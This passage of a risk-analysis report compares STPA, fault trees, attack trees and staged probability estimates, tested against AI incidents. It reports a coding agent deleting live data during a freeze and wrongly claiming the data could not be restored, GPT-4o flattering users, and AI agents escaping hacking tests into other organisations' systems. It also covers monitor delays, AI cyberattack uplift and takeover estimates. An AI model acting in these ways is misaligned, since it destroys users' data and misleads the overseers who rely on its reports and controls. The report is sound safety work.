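Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe command as "provably complete", but the analyst still has to think of each context in which a command could do harm, and may miss some.

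The analyst can also turn each unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. The last row becomes "Replit must withdraw the agent's access to live data when a freeze begins". Engineers can test this, so it is more useful to them than "the agent must behave safely".

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could come about and looks for cases where a controller gives the right command but nothing happens. The Replit deletion has at least three possible explanations.

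The first is bad feedback. A query came back empty although the database held records, and the agent's process model changed to "there is nothing here to lose". The public record doesn't include the reason the query came back empty, so the scenario is incomplete. Leveson and Thomas mark one of their own examples "This scenario needs to be finished", because nobody can prevent bad feedback without knowing what caused it.

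The agent may instead have understood the situation correctly but put its task ahead of an instruction in the chat, which would be a flaw in its control algorithm. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

In the third explanation, Lemkin was right to command a freeze, but the command never reached anything that could enforce it. This scenario needs no theory about the agent's reasoning, and it leads directly to a fix, which is sending the freeze to the database as well as to the agent.

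Lemkin nearly failed to order the rollback for a different reason. His own process model was wrong because he had relied on the agent's word that nobody could restore the data. Giving the agent better documents would help, but it would be safer for Replit to show customers their available snapshots without going through the agent. Separating the two databases would not fix this problem, which could return after any other kind of data loss.

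### Slow and missing feedback in the GPT-4o update

For the GPT-4o update, the controller is OpenAI's staff and the process is ChatGPT's behaviour towards its users. If the hazard is that ChatGPT encourages users' false beliefs or harmful impulses, two unsafe control actions are releasing an update that causes this behaviour and withdrawing that update too late.

Most of the causes were problems with feedback, and they match kinds that Leveson and Thomas list.

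| Problem with the feedback | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | No release test measured sycophancy |
| It measures the wrong thing | The small trial measured whether users liked the model |
| It arrives, but the controller doesn't act on it | Expert testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| It arrives late | The release began on Thursday, and OpenAI knew something was wrong by Sunday |

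Unlike the fault tree for this case, the table doesn't depend on how OpenAI weighted its reward signals. Whatever the combination of changes, somebody must measure sycophancy before release and be able to stop the release if the result is bad.

The late feedback suggests another requirement, that OpenAI release updates gradually. If it had given the update to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users and waited three days, about 5 million people would have been exposed by the time staff noticed the problem. But a slower release would have helped only if somebody was checking those conversations for flattery.

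STPA identifies acting too late as a danger but doesn't establish how late is too late, and many of the time limits in the handbook's examples read "TBD". It also depends on somebody naming the hazard in step 1. If nobody at OpenAI had listed harmful flattery, the later steps might never have produced a test for it.

### Google's pilot

The most quoted evidence for STPA in the software industry comes from Google, which used the method to analyse the reliability of its services. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, summarises a 2021 account by Tim Falzone and John Thomas. In five months of part-time work, two engineers found defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

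If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's work, a small effort for a company whose outages affect so many people. The pilot is a good reason to try STPA, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many incidents STPA prevents. "Would likely have prevented" is a judgement about something that didn't happen, and one of the two people who published the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The summary also mentions no second pair of engineers using another method on the same service.

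Google has since used the method more widely. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report that an analysis takes weeks of engineering work. Google's teams have found hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. The article doesn't estimate how many would have led to one.

Its main example is a 2021 outage. A Google program automatically cut the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice of the cut. When the delay ended, the service lost its resources and a significant outage followed.

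The quota program followed its design, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the wrong cut. Falzone and Treynor Sloss find that engineers often understand the command path better than the feedback path. The GPT-4o update fits that description. However, both explanations came after the event, and the quota program involved no AI model.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Researchers have since applied STPA to AI in several ways. Mylius credits Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) with using case studies of narrow AI systems to show that STPA could connect unsafe control actions to loss scenarios.

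Mylius's own study concerns a more general system, an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. He started from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch addresses the danger that the agent leaks the company's confidential code. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then worked through examples for one loss and one hazard.

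In one of his scenarios, which involves no technical fault, the company's safety team detects a leak but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish important research and the team lacks the authority to insist. A test of the AI model alone would never reveal this. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that people may miss in an unstructured discussion. He acknowledges that the original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have revealed the same causes. He was analysing a design on paper, so nobody could check whether his scenarios were realistic.

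*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make step 4 easier for people who work with AI. It takes one simple control structure, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system, and lists AI-related reasons why each part might stop working. For example, regulation may lag behind the technology, or the AI may process information much faster than the people supervising it. An analyst can use the list as a set of prompts.

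Their list leaves out groups of AI agents, AI systems that act as controllers, systems that modify their own training, and malicious people. It would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which involved 700 agents. The researchers didn't compare their framework with one built using any other method.

Of these papers, only *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements. The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning. Its neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements, so it has no separate part for navigation or obstacle avoidance that an analyst could draw as a box. The researchers therefore divided the mission into phases and ran tests to look for unsafe actions in each one.

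They tested obstacle avoidance 20 times at each wind speed.

| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 of 20 |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 |

The researchers conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This is too confident, because even 20 successes in 20 runs can only rule out a failure rate above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The fall from 19 successes to 11 is probably real, but the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

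The most useful result came from the tests without wind. The drone succeeded every time, but it flew closer to the tree than the researchers' minimum of 0.25 metres. Step 1 had defined this as a hazard, and nobody could have seen it from the success rate alone. By contrast, any engineer who thought of testing the drone in wind would have found the wind problem without STPA. The researchers then changed the training to fix both problems, but they don't report whether it worked.

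### Fifty gaps in one control model

Carlucci and colleagues, who had rejected fault trees for this purpose, carried out the broadest of these studies in June 2026. They analysed a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, which they modelled on what real companies and regulators have published. They combined STPA with two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written description of a system for missing controllers, duties and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in the work of people and machines can combine to produce a dangerous result.

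| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| STECA | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a control model with 21 rows |
| STPA | 6 losses, 8 hazards and about 250 loss scenarios, grouped into 35 types |
| FRAM | 4 patterns in which working safeguards become less effective |

Many of the STECA findings concern responsibility. The published material describes four control actions, including reporting incidents to the regulator and pausing the use of a model, without naming who performs them. It names somebody who can approve early internal use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can later restrict that use. The researchers note that companies may have filled these gaps internally, so the 50 items are gaps in a public description and do not establish 50 faults in a company.

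Other gaps concern speed. In the model, a suspicious case takes about 30 minutes to reach a human reviewer. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so it would have finished long before a reviewer saw the case. The STPA also produced a scenario in which a safety team stops an agent only after it has done harm, either because the alert arrived late or because the team knew what to do but had to wait for approval.

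The FRAM patterns can occur without any failure or mistake. In one, a company installs a new model overnight, but its monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. In another, staff make small, sensible adjustments over several months, such as removing alerts that never find anything, and all the safeguards weaken together. An STPA would have more trouble with the second pattern because no single command is clearly unsafe.

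FRAM is supposed to describe how people really work, but the researchers had only documents about how the work should be done. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice.

### Different analysts, different results

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. In the Replit case, for example, one analyst might treat Lemkin as a controller, as above, and conclude that he needed better information about snapshots. Another might place customers outside the system and never consider the rollback from his point of view.

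The usual reply is that analysts write down every judgement in an STPA, so a reviewer can trace a scenario back to a hazard and a loss and object to any step. Leveson and Thomas add that later steps can catch some mistakes. If an analyst accidentally labels a command as feedback, step 3 will miss the danger of a late command, but step 4 should catch it as late feedback. Neither safeguard helps if the analysts leave a controller out of the control structure diagram.

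STPA also takes skill. Google's trainers found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Participants struggled most with choosing the right level of detail.

None of the AI studies measured how much analysts differ, although this would be simple. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all of them. That suggests a total of around 100, of which the teams together found 70. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios. Even so, a company commissioning an important analysis would learn more from this comparison than from one team's assurance that it was thorough.

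Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate their 250 scenarios and a second copy of it to group them. They checked the scenarios themselves, but warn that using the model may have skewed which ones they considered. Two teams that use the same model could agree closely because they miss the same scenarios.

### No probabilities

An STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that failure probabilities for software and people are misleading, because neither fails at random the way metal parts wear out. Mylius makes the more modest argument that expert judgement may be the best available guide when there is little data and the possible harm is severe.

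This is reasonable for a new system, but it makes it hard for a manager to decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues list 35 types of scenario but don't rank them, because a ranking would require a company's private data on incidents and monitoring. A manager who can make only three fixes can start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses, since each scenario traces back to a loss. But many of them lead to the same losses, so this may not narrow the list much.

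### When nobody is in control

STPA also needs a control structure to analyse. In the flash crash that a trading algorithm helped cause, many firms were trading in the same market and no single firm was responsible for keeping it stable. Barrett and colleagues list systems without a single controller among the cases their framework doesn't yet cover.

A missing controller can still be a useful finding. For example, a regulator could learn that nobody has the power to enforce the constraint "prices must not collapse within minutes." Barrett and colleagues extend this argument to AI that might be impossible to control. Designers who try to draw the control structure could find that no effective one exists, and therefore that they shouldn't build the system. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether STPA can describe every way people might lose control of a very advanced AI.

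More often, a control structure exists but outsiders can't see it. The first row of the Replit table covers the people with the most power to prevent the deletion, and it contains the entry "not public". An analysis from public sources can help an analyst decide what to ask a company, but only somebody with access to the company can check the answers.

### Adding an attacker

A basic STPA does not include an attacker. To add one, Leveson and Thomas also ask in step 4 whether an adversary could have caused each flaw, or faked, altered or blocked each command or piece of feedback. The control structure and the unsafe control actions stay the same. For Replit, the analyst would add a scenario in which somebody plants an instruction that makes the agent delete live data. A variant called STPA-Sec includes security from the start.

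Worst-case thinking covers part of what an attacker does, because the analyst never assumes that bad conditions are rare. But an attacker also changes tactics after each fix, so the list of scenarios goes out of date. The analyst has to repeat step 4 whenever the defences change.

An AI agent that works against its own safeguards is harder to analyze. Mylius allowed for this possibility by treating the agent as untrusted throughout. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM cannot account for such an agent because the method assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions.

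### Has STPA predicted an AI incident?

None of the AI studies from 2025 and 2026 shows that STPA predicted an incident. The closest evidence comes from other industries. Leveson and Thomas's handbook reports cases where only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This is a fairer test than explaining an accident the analysts already know about, but the handbook gives no details of the cases.

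The study by Carlucci and colleagues, published in June 2026, did not model the conditions under which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It modelled a coding agent working on a company's own software under constant monitoring. The July agents were taking a test, in large numbers, without many of OpenAI's usual monitors. The study's control structure doesn't include the test, its impossible tasks or the message board. One of its eight hazards, that AI agents act faster than their overseers can detect and intervene, does resemble what happened that weekend, but these differences make it hard to claim the study as a success.

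Broad scenarios will also match almost anything. "Feedback missing or delayed" describes the GPT-4o update and Google's quota outage equally well, so another match would prove little. For a convincing test, a company would have to write and date a list of specific scenarios for one of its own systems, then count how many later incidents were on the list and how many were not.

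## Estimating catastrophic risk from stages

STPA gives no probabilities, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model needs some idea of how much harm the model could do. For the worst harms, such as someone using AI to plan a biological attack that kills thousands of people, there are no past cases to count. Researchers therefore split the attack into steps, estimate how much AI helps with each one, and combine the estimates.

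Suppose an attack has six necessary steps and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of passing each. The attack succeeds 1 time in 64, or 1.6%. If an AI model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.8, to 2.8%. If the model raises all six chances to 90%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.8⁶, or about 34, to 53%. Testing a model on only one step could therefore miss most of this increase, which researchers call "uplift".

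### What each stage costs an attacker

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued.

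They then asked which stages cost attackers the most. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take a typical Google security expert, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks.

| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks where it took at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
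| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, whereas its probability of success is a product. An AI model that made weaponization free would cut the average cost by 36%, so an attacker could afford about 1.6 attacks for the price of one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the AI company Magic set its danger threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. On these averages, a model would have to make the five most expensive stages free to reach that threshold, and it could do a lot of damage before then.

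Rodriguez and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 rated medium and 1 of the 12 rated hard. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. Newer models have surpassed that result, but the cost estimates are still useful because they describe attacks without AI.

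### Nine models of cybercrime

The research organisation SaferAI went further and estimated the harm in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a given period, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

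For the chance of success, they used the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK as steps and kept only those an attacker couldn't do without. They asked experts for each step's chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁)

Conditioning each step's probability on the previous step drops the kill chain's assumption that steps are independent. Conditioning on only the previous step is enough if nobody can pass it without having passed all the earlier ones. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, so this condition may not hold.

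Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without useful AI, mostly from data two or three years old. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

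With the best models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. The fall may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts made their estimates than to any effect of AI.

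The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, multiplying them would make the total too low by a factor of 37. The human experts did predict a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

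Human experts could be wrong too, and the models leave out any new defences that would lower the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their work is more useful for identifying which of the numbers two experts disagree about.

### Testing the whole attack

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on SaferAI's approach but relies less on multiplying steps. Its main evidence about AI's abilities comes from having models attempt a complete 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 steps. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 but never finished. Two models released that April finished the attack, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

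Testing a whole attack avoids the problem of dependence between steps, because the result already reflects any dependence. But with only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the two models may not differ. The success rate on a test network also doesn't establish the rate against real companies.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, though the true figure could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no extra help.

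About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, so the total is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Thousands of frauds that are certain to cost $1 billion together have the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Catastrophic risk therefore needs a separate estimate. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with a California law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but they acknowledge that this is only a rough reference point.

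### When steps depend on each other

The six-step example assumed that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next. If instead the first step has a 50% chance of success, but anyone who passes it is skilled enough to have an 80% chance at each later step, the attack succeeds 16% of the time without AI, ten times as often as before.

Even if the original six steps are independent, the estimate also changes if the attacker can try a different method, for example one that works 10% of the time.

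| Assumption | Success without AI | One step raised to 90% | All six steps raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent steps | 1.6% | 2.8% (1.8 times) | 53% (34 times) |
| Later steps easier for those who pass the first | 16% | 18–29% (1.1 to 1.8 times) | 53% (3.2 times) |
| Six independent steps and a second route | 11% | 13% (1.1 times) | 58% (5.1 times) |

The multiplier in the last column is a poor measure of danger on its own. It ranges from 3.2 to 34, although the attack with AI succeeds a little over half the time in every row. The added risk varies much less, from 37 to 52 percentage points. A developer should report the risk with and without AI as well as the ratio between them.

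AI might also help only with the second route. If it raised that route's chance from 10% to 50%, the total risk would rise from 11% to 51%, but a model of the six steps alone would show no uplift.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's method has trouble with attacks nobody has tried before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims that AI had suggested new ways to make biological weapons, and so treated AI mainly as help with known steps. A fixed list of steps is reasonable only as long as AI isn't suggesting new ones. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe.

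### Biological attacks

Estimates for biological attacks have the same structure but much less evidence behind them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a seven-step chain and argues that ESM3, an AI model for biology, could make four of the steps easier. If the chance of success at each of those four steps rose from 50% to 90%, the overall risk would be 10.5 times as high. But if the other three steps had a 1% chance each, the attack would still succeed less than once in a million attempts.

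A central question is therefore whether AI leaves such hard steps in place. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and distinguish information barriers from those that are physical or depend on practical laboratory skill. Most tests of AI models cover the information barriers. A model could do very well on these tests and still add little to the overall risk, as long as the other barriers remain.

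Those barriers may be weaker than a simple chain suggests. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker could obtain or spread a dangerous agent in several ways, so giving each stage the probability of a single method understates the risk. They conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

### Can the method work for loss of control?

Carlucci and colleagues argue that stage-based estimates do not work for loss of control, for three reasons. There is no established list of the steps that lead to it. No catastrophic cases have occurred, so there is no data for calculating a rate. Tests of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do, are too immature to supply the probabilities.

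The first reason also applies to biological misuse. Jackson and colleagues note that neither field has an equivalent of ATT&CK. Researchers have still described biological attacks as chains of five, six or seven steps, and they broadly agree on what an attacker has to accomplish. A loss of control, however, could come from a sudden escape or from years of gradually weakening oversight, and these may have no steps in common.

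The lack of past catastrophes is a weaker objection, because engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by combining failure rates for parts they have tested. A similar estimate for AI depends on whether anyone can measure the individual steps.

The incidents of 2026 help with some of those. The Hugging Face break-in and the four break-ins during Anthropic's tests are real cases of AI agents getting out of a test and into other organisations' systems. They provide evidence about early steps, such as whether isolation fails and how long people take to notice. None was a catastrophe, so they provide much less evidence about the later steps. If the five are treated as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that such a break-in leads to catastrophe is still 45%.

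Even that calculation is generous, because all five incidents happened during hacking tests and so don't give a rate for ordinary work. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face also count as one case, because they shared a message board. The 2026 incidents therefore weaken the second reason as it applies to the early steps, but barely weaken it for the last ones.

They also support the third reason. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder to attack only the named systems stopped the model far less often when the reminder came a few turns earlier. It is hard to derive a worldwide probability from a measured tendency that depends so much on where one instruction appears.

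### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate for a risk other than misuse relies on judgement instead of incident data. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gives each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
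|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
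| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, the figure Carlsmith first published in 2021. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is easy to double. It rises to about 10% if we raise the two premises at 40% to 57%, or if we decide that the AI agents of 2026 have settled the first two premises and leave the other four numbers unchanged.

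*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into a different but related set of claims, including a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems. This difference is an example of the lack of agreement about steps that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of 1 in 64, the same as in the six-step attack. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. With two left, his chance by Silver's estimates was 25%, while prediction markets gave him about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

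Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Silver should have given Trump much better odds at the fifth stage, assuming he had survived the first four. Yudkowsky also argued that forecasters forget other routes to the same result and avoid probabilities close to 100%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, explains that the markets' 75% implied roughly an 80% chance at one remaining stage and 90% at the next. Someone who finds such numbers overconfident can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

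A scoring method for biological risk shows how this could happen in AI research. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) takes the instructions that an AI model writes for making a weapon, predicts each step's chance of success and multiplies those chances together. Ten steps at 95% each give a 60% chance of overall success. If the model explains the same work in 20 steps and each still scores 95%, the overall chance falls to 36%. The more detailed instructions would look less dangerous, although they might be more useful to an attacker.

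Defenders of staged estimates reply that multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result for any number of steps, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. They attribute errors to the probabilities people choose. But Trump's victory doesn't prove that the probabilities chosen in his case were wrong, since events with a 1 in 64 chance sometimes happen.

People who avoid very low probabilities will overestimate the danger when they work from a list of alternative routes to disaster. If they give each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster comes to 65%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is about 10%. In a chain of stages, avoiding very high probabilities makes the estimate too low.

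Dependence between stages can raise or lower the risk. If AI systems caused $1 trillion of damage, as in Carlsmith's fourth premise, governments might act, making the fifth premise less likely. But a world that had failed to prevent that damage might also be bad at preventing what came next. We can't tell from the formula which effect is stronger.

Averaging reviewers' probabilities for each premise before multiplying them introduces an error that is easy to remove. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others (13 of the 15 correlations between premises were positive). Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 90% and another gives every premise 30%. Averaging first gives 60% for each premise and 4.7% overall. Multiplying each reviewer's own numbers first, then averaging the two results, gives 27%. Murray and colleagues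 avoid this error by drawing all the numbers for each simulated outcome from a single expert.

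## Comparing the methods and choosing between them

An analyst could apply stages, attack trees, fault trees or STPA to any of the six incidents, but some methods would be more useful than others. The table below scores all 24 combinations. The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably score several combinations differently.

Each combination can earn three points:

- C, for cause: the method has a place for the conditions that produced the harm, without adding anything that it doesn't ordinarily include.
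- P, for place: it points to somewhere that somebody could have stopped the harm before it happened.
- B, for beforehand: an analyst could have written the entry that earned the other points before the incident, using a method and facts available at the time.

A doubtful point counts as a no. The stages column uses whichever staged model fits the incident best, and the STPA column includes the handbook's extra question about adversaries.

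| Incident | Stages | Attack tree | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | C P B | C P B | P B | C P B |
| EchoLeak | C P | C P B | P B | C P |
| Arup fraud | C B | C P B | P B | C P B |
| Replit deletion | None | P B | C P B | C P B |
| GPT-4o update | None | None | C P | C P |
| Hugging Face break-in | P B | P B | C P | C P |
| Points out of 18 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 15 |

### The disputed scores

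Fault trees get no C for the three incidents with an adversary. A fault tree can include "an attacker sends a malicious email" as a basic event, but it treats the email as random, even though attackers look for gaps and rehearse. An analyst who accepts that simplification would give fault trees three more points, putting them ahead of STPA by 16 to 15.

Stages don't get the B for EchoLeak because the promptware chain appeared in January 2026, months after Microsoft fixed the flaw. STPA doesn't get it either, because it would have produced the requirement that Copilot must not send data outside the company, and Microsoft had already built three checks for that purpose. The hard part was finding the routes around those checks. An attack tree encourages an analyst to list these routes, for example by going through the approved web addresses and asking what each one could fetch.

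Staged models get no P for the Arup fraud because the one that fits it best has no payment phase. A generous scorer might give one for the first message, which made the employee suspicious.

The attack tree for the Replit deletion earns two points, although nobody attacked the system. A tree for the goal "destroy a customer's data through the coding agent" would have led to separate development and live databases. That is the right control, even though the reason for adding it would have been to stop an attacker.

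No method gets a B for the GPT-4o update, because each would have needed somebody to think of harmful flattery first.

In the Hugging Face case, neither a staged model nor an attack tree can include OpenAI's training and its impossible tasks. From Hugging Face's position, the cause that mattered was the vulnerability in its servers, and both methods would score three. Fault trees and STPA do not get the B because the closest thing to a dated prediction, the June 2026 analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, excluded such tests.

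These choices affect the totals too much to rank the methods by them. The difference between incidents with and without an adversary is more reliable. Stages score 7 out of 9 on the first three incidents and 2 out of 9 on the last three, and no single disputed point would close that gap.

### Hindsight

STPA gets full marks for cause and place on all six incidents but only three of the six points for B. The full marks are suspect because almost any flexible method will fit an incident once the analyst knows how it happened. Someone drawing Replit's control structure today includes the snapshots and the agent's false statement about them because news reports made both famous. An analyst working in June 2025 might have left both out.

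Broad categories add to the problem. If each of the 35 scenario types that Carlucci and colleagues list had an independent 5% chance of matching an unrelated incident by luck, at least one would match 83% of the time.

The B points give only partial protection because the person awarding them also knows what happened. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran into this problem when it asked specialists from several aviation agencies to try STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* that most participants believed STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods, but they gave that opinion years after the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

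A low-effort check is to mix real incidents with invented ones and ask analysts to fit the method to each. If the invented incidents fit just as easily, a good fit to the real ones is weak evidence for the method.

### A fairer test

A better test would start before anyone knows what will go wrong:

1. Before a company releases an AI system, give several teams the same documents and the same number of hours. At least two teams should use each method, so that a good team doesn't make its method look good.
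2. Have each team submit a dated list of specific scenarios, with the same maximum length for everyone. Otherwise the longest list has an advantage.
3. Record every incident and near miss over a fixed period, including those that the company would normally keep private.
4. Ask judges who don't know which team wrote which list to match scenarios to incidents, with some invented incidents mixed in.
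5. Score each team on the share of real incidents that it anticipated, and report the hours it spent.

The UK Ministry of Defence has come close to the first half of this. Two contractors were competing to supply the same equipment for a vehicle, and each had to list its hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the lists. By the end of the assessment, one contractor had 40 hazards and the other had 41, with 35 in common. The same overlap calculation as for the two imaginary STPA teams gives an estimated total of:

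40 × 41 ÷ 35 ≈ 47

The contractors found 46 hazards between them, so they probably missed only about one. But they used the same safety standard and the same description of what the equipment had to do, so they may have missed the same hazards. Caseley and colleagues therefore also describe a validity score, the share of hazards in later accident reports that an analysis had identified.

Matching the lists took judgement because, for example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful workplace, poor training and poor manuals. Halfway through the assessment, a different auditor had found only 22 hazards in common between lists of 45 and 33. The contractors' work probably improved after that, but some of the change in overlap may have come from the later auditor's way of matching.

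A test on AI systems would need many incidents. If analysts anticipate 60% of them with one method and 40% with another, the test needs about 100 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies will have 100 serious incidents with one system, so most of the sample would have to be near misses.

A company that receives a good list will fix the problems on it, preventing the incidents that would have proved the list right. Hiding the lists to protect the experiment would be ethically indefensible. The judges could instead credit any scenario that the company reproduces in its own testing before fixing it.

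A compromise is to use a past incident that the analysts haven't heard of. Such incidents are easier to find at obscure factories than in AI, where the best-documented ones are famous. Using a language model to suggest scenarios makes this harder still, because the incident may be in the model's training data.

### Side-by-side studies from other industries

Engineers have compared STPA with older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had students apply three methods to three systems. One was Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each part could fail and work out the effects. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysed the same car system with both methods. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss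 prevention*, describes a comparison of STPA with a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) at a fertilizer plant. In a HAZOP, a team considers deviations from the intended design, such as "no flow" in a pipe.

| Comparison | Analysts | What they found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors, car brakes and aircraft collision warnings (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner) | 21 students in three groups | Share of all safety requirements: fault trees 23%, FMEA 33%, STPA 44% | Fault trees 88 minutes, FMEA 94, STPA 116 |
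| Collision avoidance in a car (Sulaman and colleagues) | One per method | FMEA 21 hazards, STPA 22; 30 different hazards in all | No figure |
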